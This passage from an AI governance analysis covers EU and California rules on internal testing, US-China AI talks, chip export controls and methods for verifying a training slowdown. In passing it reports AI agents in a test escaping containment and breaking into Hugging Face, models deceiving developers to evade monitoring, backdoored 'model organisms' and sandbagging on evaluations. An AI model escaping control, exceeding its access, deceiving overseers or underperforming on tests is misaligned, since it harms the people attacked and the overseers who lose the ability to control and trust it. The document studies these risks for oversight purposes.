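Bloomberg's sources also described a possible legal argument that the incidents show a failure to assess risks during internal research. This looks stronger than an argument based on the escape alone, because both companies already sell models in Europe and Article 55 requires them to assess the risks of developing those models. The Commission would still have to connect the models that escaped to the ones on sale. To impose a fine, it must also show that the company acted intentionally or negligently. OpenAI's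 failure to act on the warning signs in May would matter here. The companies may reply that the Commission had no power to fine anyone when the incidents happened.

The Commission also has political reasons to hesitate, since President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. A regulator can in practice suspend a rule without asking the legislature by choosing not to enforce it, and outsiders may not be able to tell that choice from a slow investigation.

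### California's rules on internal use

California's Senate Bill 53 avoids the European dispute by explicitly covering internal use. Large developers must assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own frontier models, whether or not those models are on the market. These include the risk that a model gets around the developer's oversight. According to Huxiu, the compute used to retrain a model also counts towards the law's threshold.

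California's enforcement powers are much weaker, however. A developer writes its own safety framework and promises to follow it. The law gives the state no power to inspect a model's weights or keep the model off the market, and the highest penalty is $1 million per violation.

The duty to report incidents has gaps too. A developer must report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. It must also report a model that deceives it to get around monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happened outside an evaluation designed to provoke such behaviour. A break-in that happened during a test and injured no one could fall outside both rules. Illinois's law goes somewhat further, because it refers to development as well as deployment and requires an outside audit every year.

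### How to limit a testing exception

Safety research would suffer without some exemption. Evaluators have to switch off a model's safeguards to find out what it can do, and some experiments require a model that is dangerous by design, which researchers call a *model organism*. Pistillo cites a team that trained models to have a hidden harmful behaviour and then checked whether ordinary safety training removed it. If the law treated every such experiment like a commercial release, developers would probably test less and discover dangers later.

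European chemicals law offers a model for limiting the exception because it combines tests of amount, purpose, place and prior notice. It regulates scientific research more lightly if the research uses less than one tonne of a substance a year under controlled conditions. Research aimed at a product can involve larger amounts, up to full-scale production, and a company can get a five-year exemption from registering the substance if it notifies the EU's chemicals agency.

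A size limit is the easiest to write but suits AI poorly, because the most capable models most need testing. Pistillo also points out that pure science can be done on an enormous scale, as at the CERN particle accelerator. A law could instead limit how many copies of a model run at once. A far smaller test than OpenAI's might have done less damage at Hugging Face, but under such a limit evaluators would learn less about how large groups of agents behave.

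The purpose of the work is harder to check. Pistillo would count research into a model's inner workings as science, and work on a better training method as product development. But the results of such research can soon feed into product development, and an inspector who sees a model running on a cluster cannot tell why it is running. An exception may also grow even when its purpose really is safety, as happened with the small nuclear experiments at Los Alamos.

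Limiting the exemption by place would cover a test only while the model runs in a closed, monitored environment. The Commission official's reading also depends on containment, but it takes effect only after the model escapes. A better rule would make containment a condition of the exemption, so that an inspector could check for a route to the internet before the test began. No developer can guarantee a flawless environment, so the rule would have to specify which attacks the environment must withstand. Tests that need live internet access could have a separate procedure. The Act already has one for high-risk systems such as hiring software. It requires a plan covering the people involved, the duration and the monitoring, according to Springlex's *Article 60 Testing of high-risk AI systems in real world conditions*.

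Prior notice would require a developer to tell the regulator which model it is about to test, which safeguards it will switch off, when the test will end and who can stop it. The regulator would have to protect this information, since it would help rivals and attackers. It could then compare a victim's report with a list of current tests. With such a list, a regulator could have asked OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in on the day it became public. Having to describe tests in advance would also make it harder for a developer to claim, after an incident, that ordinary internal use had been a test.

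## The United States and China: talks without limits on training

European and American laws cannot slow down a model that a developer trains and uses only in China; only the Chinese government could. In 2026 the American and Chinese governments began a dialogue on AI and promised to set up a channel for dealing with serious incidents. They did not agree to any limits on training, so neither had such a commitment to suspend.

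### The September summit

The two governments held their first formal talks on AI in May 2024, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, but that meeting mostly prepared for later ones. President Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, agreed on a new dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) by the state news agency Xinhua.

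On 20 September, during trade talks held days before Xi's state visit to Washington, American officials proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, the Ukrainian news site LB.ua reported. In the same round of talks, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, held the first session of the new AI dialogue. They exchanged views on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to meet again before the end of November, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

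Trump and Xi then endorsed the dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, according to a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that analysts saw no major breakthrough but thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

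The governments published separate accounts that differed even on what to call the technology. The White House wrote that the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence", while Chinese officials kept calling it AI. This difference is harmless in itself, but the parties have no common text to settle a dispute, as was also the case in the nuclear test moratorium of 1958.

Trump had ruled out more ambitious results before the summit. He wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi said at the White House that AI must always remain under human control.

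### The dialogue planned for November

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides' next step to be exchanging best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The exchange would not directly restrain anyone, but governments that test models in similar ways would find it easier to agree later on what counts as a dangerous one.

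Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen. They agreed to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). They also promised to cooperate more on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. The Taiwanese news site udn gave 27 November as the date of the next AI dialogue session, but it is unclear whether it took place.

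### What an incident channel would need

In September the White House set no date for opening the channel. The Greek technology site InfoCom noted that it was also unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to share. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked who would be at each end and whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled break-in or a market crash.

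The best argument for the channel is that an accident can look like an attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in the same article, imagined AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. He thought it was unclear how either government could now assure the other that the intrusion was not deliberate.

Experts who spoke to VOA, the American state broadcaster, suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge would include any autonomous agent that gained unauthorised access to websites in the other country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished research accidents from deliberate attacks, and wanted both leaders told quickly about anything that affected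 nuclear command systems.

A low threshold would produce many more warnings, since few of the unauthorised actions that OpenAI disclosed in 2026 would have met Chan's test.

Triolo also pointed out that each government would first need a system to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The United States had only the beginnings of one, because the federal task force's October demand for such reports probably had no legal force.

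Even a company that wants to report may not know what its models have done. OpenAI did not learn that its agents had attacked Hugging Face until four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. If the victim had been a Chinese power company, an American official on the hotline could not honestly have said during those four days whether the attack came from an American laboratory.

The channel would do little to verify a limit on training, because it depends on each government to report its own problems. A government secretly breaking the limit would have no reason to report it.

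### Human control of military AI

The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said on television that Trump and Xi had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement after the talks included the agreement.

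Bessent described the rule in two ways. He said at one point that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and at another he limited the rule to "major" actions. The first version would cover a drone choosing a single target, but the second might not. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report, raised the related question of whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike.

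The Chinese account was more general. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called on both countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and to keep it under human control. Centrum.cz noted that the Chinese foreign ministry named no limits on military systems. Joe Biden and Xi had agreed in 2024 that humans must decide on the use of nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers many more operations than that agreement, but its meaning is less certain.

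Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how it would check the other's compliance. Checking would be difficult even with inspectors, because an officer who studies a machine's recommendation leaves much the same record as one who approves it without reading it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on such recommendations unless the two countries clearly defined which decisions humans must make. A government could therefore abandon the understanding gradually, without anyone deciding to suspend it.

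The two militaries were also working on a memorandum about preventing accidents, which Beijing had revealed after the September summit. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported that progress was slow in November because American officials disagreed among themselves.

### Chip controls in the same weeks

Three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced AI chips. Chinese companies could previously rent computing power from data centres in other countries, which Washington considered a loophole in its export controls, according to CNA's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says*. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reported that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and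 wrote the rule. Bessent, who heads the Treasury, was also leading the talks on shared risks at the time.

The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, forecast that nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from rented overseas data centres by the end of 2027, and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* cites both figures. If the United States closed both routes completely and China found no replacement, China would have only about three-fifths of the computing power in the forecast, though enforcement is unlikely to be that effective.

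The H200 is the most advanced Nvidia chip that China may buy with a licence. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to develop their own chips, though he thought they were probably many years behind.

China's commerce ministry said the new rule violated understandings between the two presidents, and threatened countermeasures. But on 24 November it extended a pause in its own export restrictions on gallium, germanium and antimony, metals that American manufacturers need. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the ministry, said China was showing "some patience" and still had many options.

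The dispute could easily affect the AI talks, which both governments conduct through their trade negotiators. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, a few weeks after Trump and Xi are due to meet in Miami, according to Sky News Arabia. If the truce collapsed, either government could stop attending the talks without giving notice or breaking a treaty.

### How far ahead the United States is

The United States has received roughly seven times as much computing power as China since 2022, but its lead in AI models is much smaller. Finke puts that lead at about seven months, and another estimate is 6 to 12 months. Trump claimed after the September summit that the United States was one to two years ahead, CBS News reported.

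The difference may be partly because a follower can avoid the leader's mistakes and so needs less computing power to reach the same point. Estimates based on public models can also miss models that developers keep for internal use. If American companies hold back more than Chinese ones do, the real gap is wider than it looks.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and he told a panel covered by VOA that this complicates any talks on cooperation. A country that expects to catch up has little reason to accept a pause that stops both sides where they are, because the pause would preserve the other's lead. It might prefer a common ceiling, since it could keep working until it reached the ceiling too, whereas the leader would prefer the pause.

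### Slowing down by no more than the lead

Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, unless authoritarian states slow down as well. Suppose that Chinese developers keep up their current pace and American developers work at a fraction *s* of theirs. After *t* months, a lead of *L* months has shrunk to

*L* − (1 − *s*)*t*.

The table shows how long different leads would last.

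| Lead at the start | Full stop | Half speed | Three-quarters speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 7 months | 14 months | 28 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |
| 24 months | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |

Slowing down would take longer to use up a lead than stopping completely, but the total delay would be the same. At half speed, American developers would use up a seven-month lead in 14 months. They would have done seven months' worth of work in that time, seven months less than they would have done at full speed.

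Amodei wanted an extra year or two, but a seven-month lead would cover little more than half of the first year. The rest would have to come from a longer lead or an agreement with China, which is why his three-step plan includes both chip controls and coordination with authoritarian governments. The two may conflict, because chip controls that lengthen the lead also give Beijing a grievance to raise in the talks.

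The calculation is simpler than reality. The lead would last longer if Chinese developers learn partly from American models, because they would also slow down when the Americans did. The lead would run out sooner if they were adding chips quickly, as in Gan's model of a mutual pause. Amodei would also probably not want to use up the whole lead, because without one the United States could not respond if it discovered a secret Chinese project.

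### The view that any slowdown helps China

Citing Axios, the Chinese news site Guancha reported in *美财长贝森特：美方愿与中方讨论人工智能“共同风险”* (2026) that the Trump administration had rejected industry calls to slow down, stressing that the United States was in a fierce race with China. Bessent later argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using.

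If China does not slow down, every month of American restraint shortens the United States' lead. But the lead gives the country extra time for safety work only if it uses some of it to slow down. The lead also offers little protection against failures at home. American models carried out the attack on Hugging Face and the other escapes that led developers to pause that summer, and being ahead of China would not have prevented any of them.

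Trump's own estimate is also hard to reconcile with his policy. If the United States is one to two years ahead, it can accept the delay Amodei wanted without falling behind. Chan thinks Trump's confidence makes him more willing to approve talks, but still considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely" in the foreseeable future.

Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, takes a third view, that an American pause could persuade China to negotiate. The summits provide no evidence on this, because the United States did not offer to slow down.

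### What Chinese officials ask for

Chinese officials present development and control as parts of the same task. In May the foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that the two leading AI powers needed to promote development and improve governance together. In September Xi spoke of a responsibility "to develop and manage AI for good". Neither man named slowing development as an aim.

Chinese officials also want a wider forum. When a journalist asked in September whether the dialogue with Washington was enough to govern AI worldwide, Guo said the United Nations should be the main channel. He described the bilateral talks as part of a stable relationship based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). But Trump told the Shenzhen summit that he opposed "any form of globalist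 regulation" of AI, VOA reported. A limit on training that needed the UN's approval would therefore face opposition in Washington even before talks on its terms began.

Reciprocity matters in the chip dispute too. He Weiwen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, told Global Times, a state-run newspaper, that the United States needed to take concrete steps to address the problems it had introduced. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, denied in December that the United States was trying to strangle China, but insisted on a "favorable balance of power" in the region. American officials can regard the chip controls as compatible with cooperation on safety, but Chinese officials have less reason to, because a slowdown under such controls could leave China permanently behind.

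Trump has described Xi's position inconsistently. In September he said that China, like him, wanted to leave AI as it was. In November, according to Mint, he told Fox News that both leaders wanted regulations.

### The July petition

On 28 July 2026, before the autumn summits, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. They made the request in the "Pacing the Frontier" statement, which more than 1,100 employees had signed.

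The petition asked the government to prepare for a slowdown, not to begin one. With suitable tools, each country could confirm that the other was keeping to a limit, for example by checking that a group of chips was running finished models and not training new ones. The United States would then no longer have to limit its slowdown to the size of its lead over China, because China would be slowing down too. Amodo builds such tools and would benefit from government support, but the argument does not depend on its products.

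In September the administration rejected calls to slow down, but it was not responding specifically to the petition. That refusal does not rule out funding the research, since a government can pay for verification tools without deciding to use them. A government might even want the tools while it is racing, in case its lead shrinks or a serious accident changes its mind. If negotiators had no tested tools at that point, they would have to trust each other or wait for engineers to build some.

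## Monitoring compute, and what a gap in inspection allows

In July 2026, AI employees asked for tools to verify a slowdown. Researchers had already published several designs, most of which start from chips, which are easier to track than data or algorithms. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues expect monitoring chips to remain useful even if AI methods change, because any AI has to run on hardware.

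Inspectors who start from the chips must find them, count them, confirm what they are running, and certify that a developer tested its models as it claims. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how to do all four for projects that use thousands of chips for months. Mauricio Baker also wrote the earlier study of nuclear verification.

### Finding the chips

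Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, which may be hard to find. The supply chain is narrow enough for this. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and ASML alone makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Inspectors could record each new chip at the factory and check it again whenever it changed hands, until its owner destroyed it.

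Chips that companies have already sold are harder to trace. Researchers know who owns about three-quarters of the world's frontier chips, and further work could probably identify many of the other owners. That would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for, so the largest hidden cluster could have at most about that many.

A chip can also help report its location by exchanging signals with several servers around the world, since the delays show roughly where it is. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work notes that current chips do not protect the necessary digital key well enough against a capable state.

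American export controls are providing a test of such tools. At the end of November 2026 Nvidia said it would require some AI cloud companies abroad to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying which chips they have and where. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reported that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips. That number is equal to about half a per cent of the world's frontier chips. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would make chipmakers track their advanced processors and report suspected diversions, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

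The chip industry's trade association called the bill's requirements untested and potentially unworkable. But Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reported that Bill Foster, a congressman co-sponsoring the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could comply. Nvidia never put this in writing, though its November announcement makes Foster's account more plausible. Infobae also reported that CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a Georgetown University study, found that signals from the chips are the cheapest way to verify their location.

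*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) recommends export controls as a testing ground for treaty verification. Nvidia can rely on its customers to cooperate if they want more chips, though, while a treaty would also have to work against a government that was trying to cheat. Some of the paper's methods are already fairly well established, such as video tours of a data centre in which the auditor directs the camera.

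### Counting chips and their working hours

Inspectors could start visiting declared data centres almost immediately. They would count the chips, look for signs of tampering and install cameras. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such inspections as ready for use, but notes that they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

Arms control organisations have solved this partly with equipment. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, examined 33 treaties and found that international inspectorates use remote monitoring eight or nine times as often as states that inspect each other. They recommend continuous monitoring for AI too, with visits to investigate anything unusual. This would also reduce the number of inspectors needed, and good ones would be expensive. Nuclear and chemical inspectors earn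 $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a frontier developer may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

Inspectors need a declaration to check their count against. Nuclear facilities give the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) an itemised list of all their nuclear material. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, suggests that data centres confidentially submit a similar list of their chips, memory and networking equipment. Krawec considers this unlikely in the near future, because no existing authority could demand the lists.

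A complete count of the chips still doesn't show how much work they have done. Inspectors can check that with *compute accounting*, which compares the work a data centre's owner declares with the work the chips did. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, which gives it 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. The owner declares 5 million hours of serving customers, 1.5 million hours of research and 0.7 million idle hours. A busy chip uses much more electricity than an idle one, so inspectors can check the declaration with power meters. If the readings suggest 7 million hours of work, the owner has to explain the extra half a million hours.

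Real measurements would be less precise than this. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies log every job their chips run and publish the totals for each type of work. They think a basic version would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, but that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent even if a company tried hard to cheat.

### Confirming what the chips are running

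A developer might declare the right number of hours but lie about what it did with them. Inspectors can check for this by repeating a sample of the work. During training, a developer regularly saves copies of the model, called *checkpoints*. It would declare these together with the data and code it used between them. The inspectors would choose some checkpoints at random, repeat the training that followed each one, and check whether the result approximately matched the next checkpoint.

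They would not need to repeat much. If a developer has falsified a fraction *f* of the stretches and inspectors repeat *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one false stretch is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

If 5 per cent of the stretches were false, inspectors who re-ran 20 at random would have a 64 per cent chance of finding a false one, and re-running 60 would raise that chance to 95 per cent. These figures assume that re-running a false stretch always exposes it, but researchers are still developing tests for fabricated records. Re-running also cannot detect work that the developer never declared, so inspectors would still need compute accounting.

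*Network taps* can help inspectors detect undeclared work. They record a sample of the data that passes between the machines in a cluster, and inspectors compare it with what the declared jobs should have produced. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines one such device. Taps at the edge of a cluster could work with existing equipment but would cover only part of the traffic. Manufacturers would have to redesign the hardware around the chips for taps to cover all of it.

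Scher and Thiergart also suggest limiting the connections between chips. For example, a data centre could have groups of 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and slow links to everything else. The slow links could carry answers to users' questions, but not the much larger amounts of data that chips need to exchange during a big training run. This would probably require only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not have to read anyone's code.

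Chips could also sign a record of each job they run. This would give inspectors the most complete view, but it depends on security features inside chips that the inspected country may have designed or made itself. If those features proved too weak, the owners might have to replace the chips. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million of Nvidia's H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

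### Certifying that a developer ran its evaluations

An agreement may require developers to test their models for dangerous abilities and hold back those that fail. A rival then needs to know that the developer tested the right model and reported the result honestly. The developer wants to protect its model and the evaluator wants to keep the test questions secret, so neither will want to show the other everything.

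One solution is a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved. The developer loads the encrypted model and the evaluator the encrypted test. The chip runs the test and signs the result, which may be only a pass or fail. The evaluator can later check that the developer is using the model that was tested. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried a version of this with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

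Current chips may not be secure enough for a test between rival states, so Baker and colleagues propose a backup test on separate chips, preferably with different questions. An embedded evaluator could watch a test in person, but a foreign government would have to trust that person's account. The developer would also have to repeat the test as it trained the model further, since an old result is weak evidence about the updated model.

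Certification would stop a developer from inventing a result or testing a weaker model, but it could not make a poor test informative. MIRI writes that AI abilities were still growing faster in 2026 than evaluators' ability to test them. Harack and colleagues list *sandbagging*, in which a model does worse on a test than it could, as an unsolved problem.

### Keeping secrets from the inspectors

To re-run a developer's work, inspectors need the developer's model, data and code, which are its most valuable secrets. Several of the schemes therefore rely on a *mutually trusted data centre*. The inspectors supply and guard the chips, so they can trust the results. The inspected party controls everything that leaves the building, so it can limit what the inspectors learn. The inspectors might receive only a yes or a no, which is one bit, whereas copying a model with a trillion 16-bit parameters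 would take 16 trillion bits.

Taps and sensors need similar precautions, because a hidden function could turn them into tools for spying or sabotage. Both sides could agree on a simple public design, scan the finished devices, take apart a random sample and keep the rest off the internet. Human inspectors remember what they see, so a host would escort them, as in nuclear arms control. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI auditors might eventually do some of the inspections, since operators could wipe the AI's memory afterwards.

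### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues arrange these methods into six *layers*, each of which could in principle check compliance by itself:

- security features inside the chips;
- network taps;
- power meters and other sensors, together with re-running;
- whistleblower programmes;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence agencies.

A cheat will exploit the weakest part of a layer, so perfect records of declared chips are of little use if nobody is looking for undeclared ones. But a cheat has to get past every layer to avoid detection. If each of the six had only a 30 per cent chance of detecting a violation, and they worked independently, the chance that at least one would detect it would be 1 − 0.7^6, or about 88 per cent. The true figure would be lower if a single flaw weakened several layers. For example, taps and re-running might both rely on the same trusted data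 centre.

The layers based on people also protect the technical ones. A government would need engineers, suppliers and maintenance staff to tamper with chips or sensors on a large scale, and any of them might reveal it. OpenAI credited 287 people for contributing to GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 for Gemini.

Whistleblowers need a safe way to report. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees confidentially read some of what their employer has declared, so they can recognise false statements. Employees would also meet inspectors regularly in person. If everyone attends these meetings, an employer can't tell who reported something. Anonymous reporting and financial rewards could help too. But a government could restrict a secret project to a small group of loyal people, and it will need fewer of them as AI does more of the research.

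### What is ready

The table draws mainly on Baker and colleagues and on Scher and Thiergart.

| Method | Readiness | New hardware | Protection for secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections and cameras | Ready | None beyond ordinary cameras | The host escorts inspectors |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Ready, but of uncertain reliability | None | Both sides agree on a narrow list of subjects |
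| Location signals from chips | In limited commercial use | Better protection against tampering | Signals can reveal only a general location |
| Re-running declared work | Needs research | A mutually trusted data centre | Only a short result leaves the building |
| Network taps and power sensors | Need research | Perhaps one device per chip, so millions in total | Both sides vet the devices and keep them offline |
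| Records signed by chips | Need research | Possibly new chips | Chips run only approved tests on encrypted data |

Harack and colleagues conclude that states cannot yet verify compliance with rules on data centre computing, but could after about five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about an urgent agreement, because enough physical access can often make up for missing technology.

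In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a post on the forum LessWrong, David (in Somerville) (2026) expects that a treaty to pause training now would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Inspectors can confirm that a chip is off much more easily than they can confirm that it is only serving customers. Better verification tools would let owners turn their data centres back on to serve customers, which would make a pause much cheaper.

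Few people are building verification devices. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes a small group of engineers. Baker and colleagues identified $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one leading type of verification device, and expected another $2 million to $10 million in 2025 for hardware of this kind.

### The arithmetic of a suspension

Suppose that a country has 100,000 chips under inspection, about one in 200 of the world's frontier chips, and shuts the inspectors out for 90 days. Each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and achieves 40 per cent of that in practice. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the chips can perform

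100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

By the same calculation, 16 such chips could perform about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year. The next table shows how long each group would need to reach various limits. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) lists the legal limits, including an American order that lapsed in January 2025.

| Limit or comparison | FLOP | 100,000 chips | 16 chips |
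|---|---|---|---|
| Ban in a draft treaty | 10^24 | 7 hours | 5 years |
| EU threshold for systemic risk | 10^25 | 3 days | 50 years |
| California's law and the lapsed American order | 10^26 | 29 days | 500 years |
| Largest known training run | 5 × 10^26 | 145 days | 2,500 years |
| Highest ban in the proposals that *How to Catch a GPU* compares | 10^27 | 290 days | 5,000 years |

In 90 days, the large group could reach three times California's compute threshold, or about three-fifths of the compute used in the largest known training run. In a year, the small group would reach only a fifth of the level at which the draft treaty bans training, but the treaty would have inspectors monitor runs from 10^22 FLOP. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which contains the draft treaty, estimates that 16 H100s could reach 10^22 FLOP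 in about a week. At the speed assumed here, they would need 18 days, so such estimates can easily differ by a factor of two or three.

These figures are upper limits. The chips may have served customers or stood idle, and a successful training run also needs good data and earlier experiments. Inspectors can still use the limits to decide which gaps in monitoring matter. If their only concern was frontier training, they could safely ignore a small university cluster for a year. A cluster of 100,000 chips could pass the European threshold in one unmonitored long weekend.

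A margin of error is in effect a small, permanent gap in inspection. If inspectors could not account for 6 per cent of the work of these 100,000 chips, about 7.6 × 10^25 FLOP could go undetected in a year, more than seven times the European threshold.

A gap also makes cheating more attractive. In Gan's model of a mutual pause, the follower initially needs 12 months to catch up in secret, and the leader deters it with a 32 per cent chance of finding out in time. Suppose that the follower starts cheating on the day it shuts the inspectors out for three months. If they learn nothing about those months later, only nine months remain for a timely discovery, and its probability falls to 25 per cent. With Gan's payoffs, the follower can then expect

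0.25 × 1.0 + 0.75 × 3.2 = 2.65

from cheating, against 2.5 from keeping the agreement. Inspectors could restore the balance by monitoring about a third more intensively for the remaining nine months. That works early in the pause, but Gan also calculates what the two countries would be willing to pay. In the example, the monitoring needed for deterrence costs more than the agreement is worth once there are fewer than 6.9 months in which to find a violation. A year into the pause, the follower can catch up in 8.6 months, so a three-month gap leaves only 5.6.

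Chips that need a regular licence to run could limit the damage. If each licence lasted seven days and inspectors stopped renewing it when a country shut them out, the 100,000 chips could perform at most about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP before they stopped. Foster plans to introduce a bill next year that would require licences for advanced chips. Licensing would also give whoever issued the licences great power over another country's economy, so Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties should have to approve any shutdown. For licensing to work, the chips would have to be ones that a state could not unlock by itself.

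### Why returning inspectors cannot simply resume

Nuclear inspectors try to maintain *continuity of knowledge*, an unbroken record of where nuclear material is and what has happened to it. They measure the material once, then use seals and cameras to show that nobody has moved it between visits, so they don't have to measure everything again. If someone breaks a seal or switches off a camera, the inspectors can no longer assume that what they knew before is still true.

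Continuous monitoring under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles required inspectors on site. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount that thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years and watched every truck that left. If they had gone home for a few months, they could have counted the missiles at the factory when they returned, but not the ones that had left.

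Nuclear inspectors who return after a gap can at least draw up a *material balance*. They add declared arrivals to the last verified stock, subtract declared departures, and compare the result with what they find. If a site had 100 kilograms, received 20 and sent away 30, it should have 90. If the inspectors find only 84, the operator has to account for the other 6. But the inspectors may not discover where the missing material went, and they depend on the operator's records for the time they were away.

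A balance of this kind can account for AI chips but not for how they were used. Inspectors might return after 90 days and find all 100,000 chips in their racks, but a chip looks the same whether it was used to train a model, used to answer questions or left idle. A model trained in that time would be only a file, which the developer could have copied elsewhere.

The inspectors could compare electricity bills with the declared work, re-run a sample of it if the developer had saved its checkpoints, and interview staff. These methods can show that the declared work was genuine, but it is much harder to prove that nothing else happened, especially if the only records from those months belong to the party under suspicion.

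The states would then have to decide how to respond to an uncertain finding. Baker and colleagues describe a series of steps, starting with requests for clarification and moving on to closer inspection, a temporary shutdown of some clusters and partial penalties. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want unusual readings to trigger inspections automatically, because states have been reluctant to accuse a country with a powerful ally.

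An agreement could reduce the problem by treating a suspension of visits separately from a suspension of monitoring. Inspectors under New START stopped visiting in 2020 and never came back, but sealed devices in a data centre could keep recording without inspectors present. The data could stay in the country until they returned. If the host did not want the devices running either, it could switch the chips off under seal. If it refused both, the other governments would know at once and could infer something about its intentions, but they would still not know what its chips were doing.

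### When less compute is enough

The main objection to all these schemes is that better algorithms keep reducing the compute a dangerous model needs. An agreement would have to lower its limits to keep up, and inspectors would have to find and monitor ever smaller groups of chips.

Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10^27 FLOP today, and better algorithms cut this by two-thirds every year. At the speed assumed above, a developer that wanted the ability within a year would need about 79,000 chips now, 26,000 next year and 8,800 the year after. Faster chips would reduce these numbers further.

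In *How to Catch a GPU*, Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten call the point at which a policy stops working the *enforcement breaking point*. They examined three tasks and found that the search for hidden sites fails first. If sites aren't deliberately hidden, inspectors could still find most of those with the power of at least 10,000 H100s, mainly by satellite. Smaller sites are much harder to tell from ordinary buildings, and there are many more buildings to check. If a state tries to hide a site, even one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s might escape notice. In the example above, the ability would come within reach of a 10,000-chip site in about two years.

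The estimate of 10,000 rests on one study of public images. Intelligence agencies may do better, and Koopmanschap and Barten did not try to estimate how much better.

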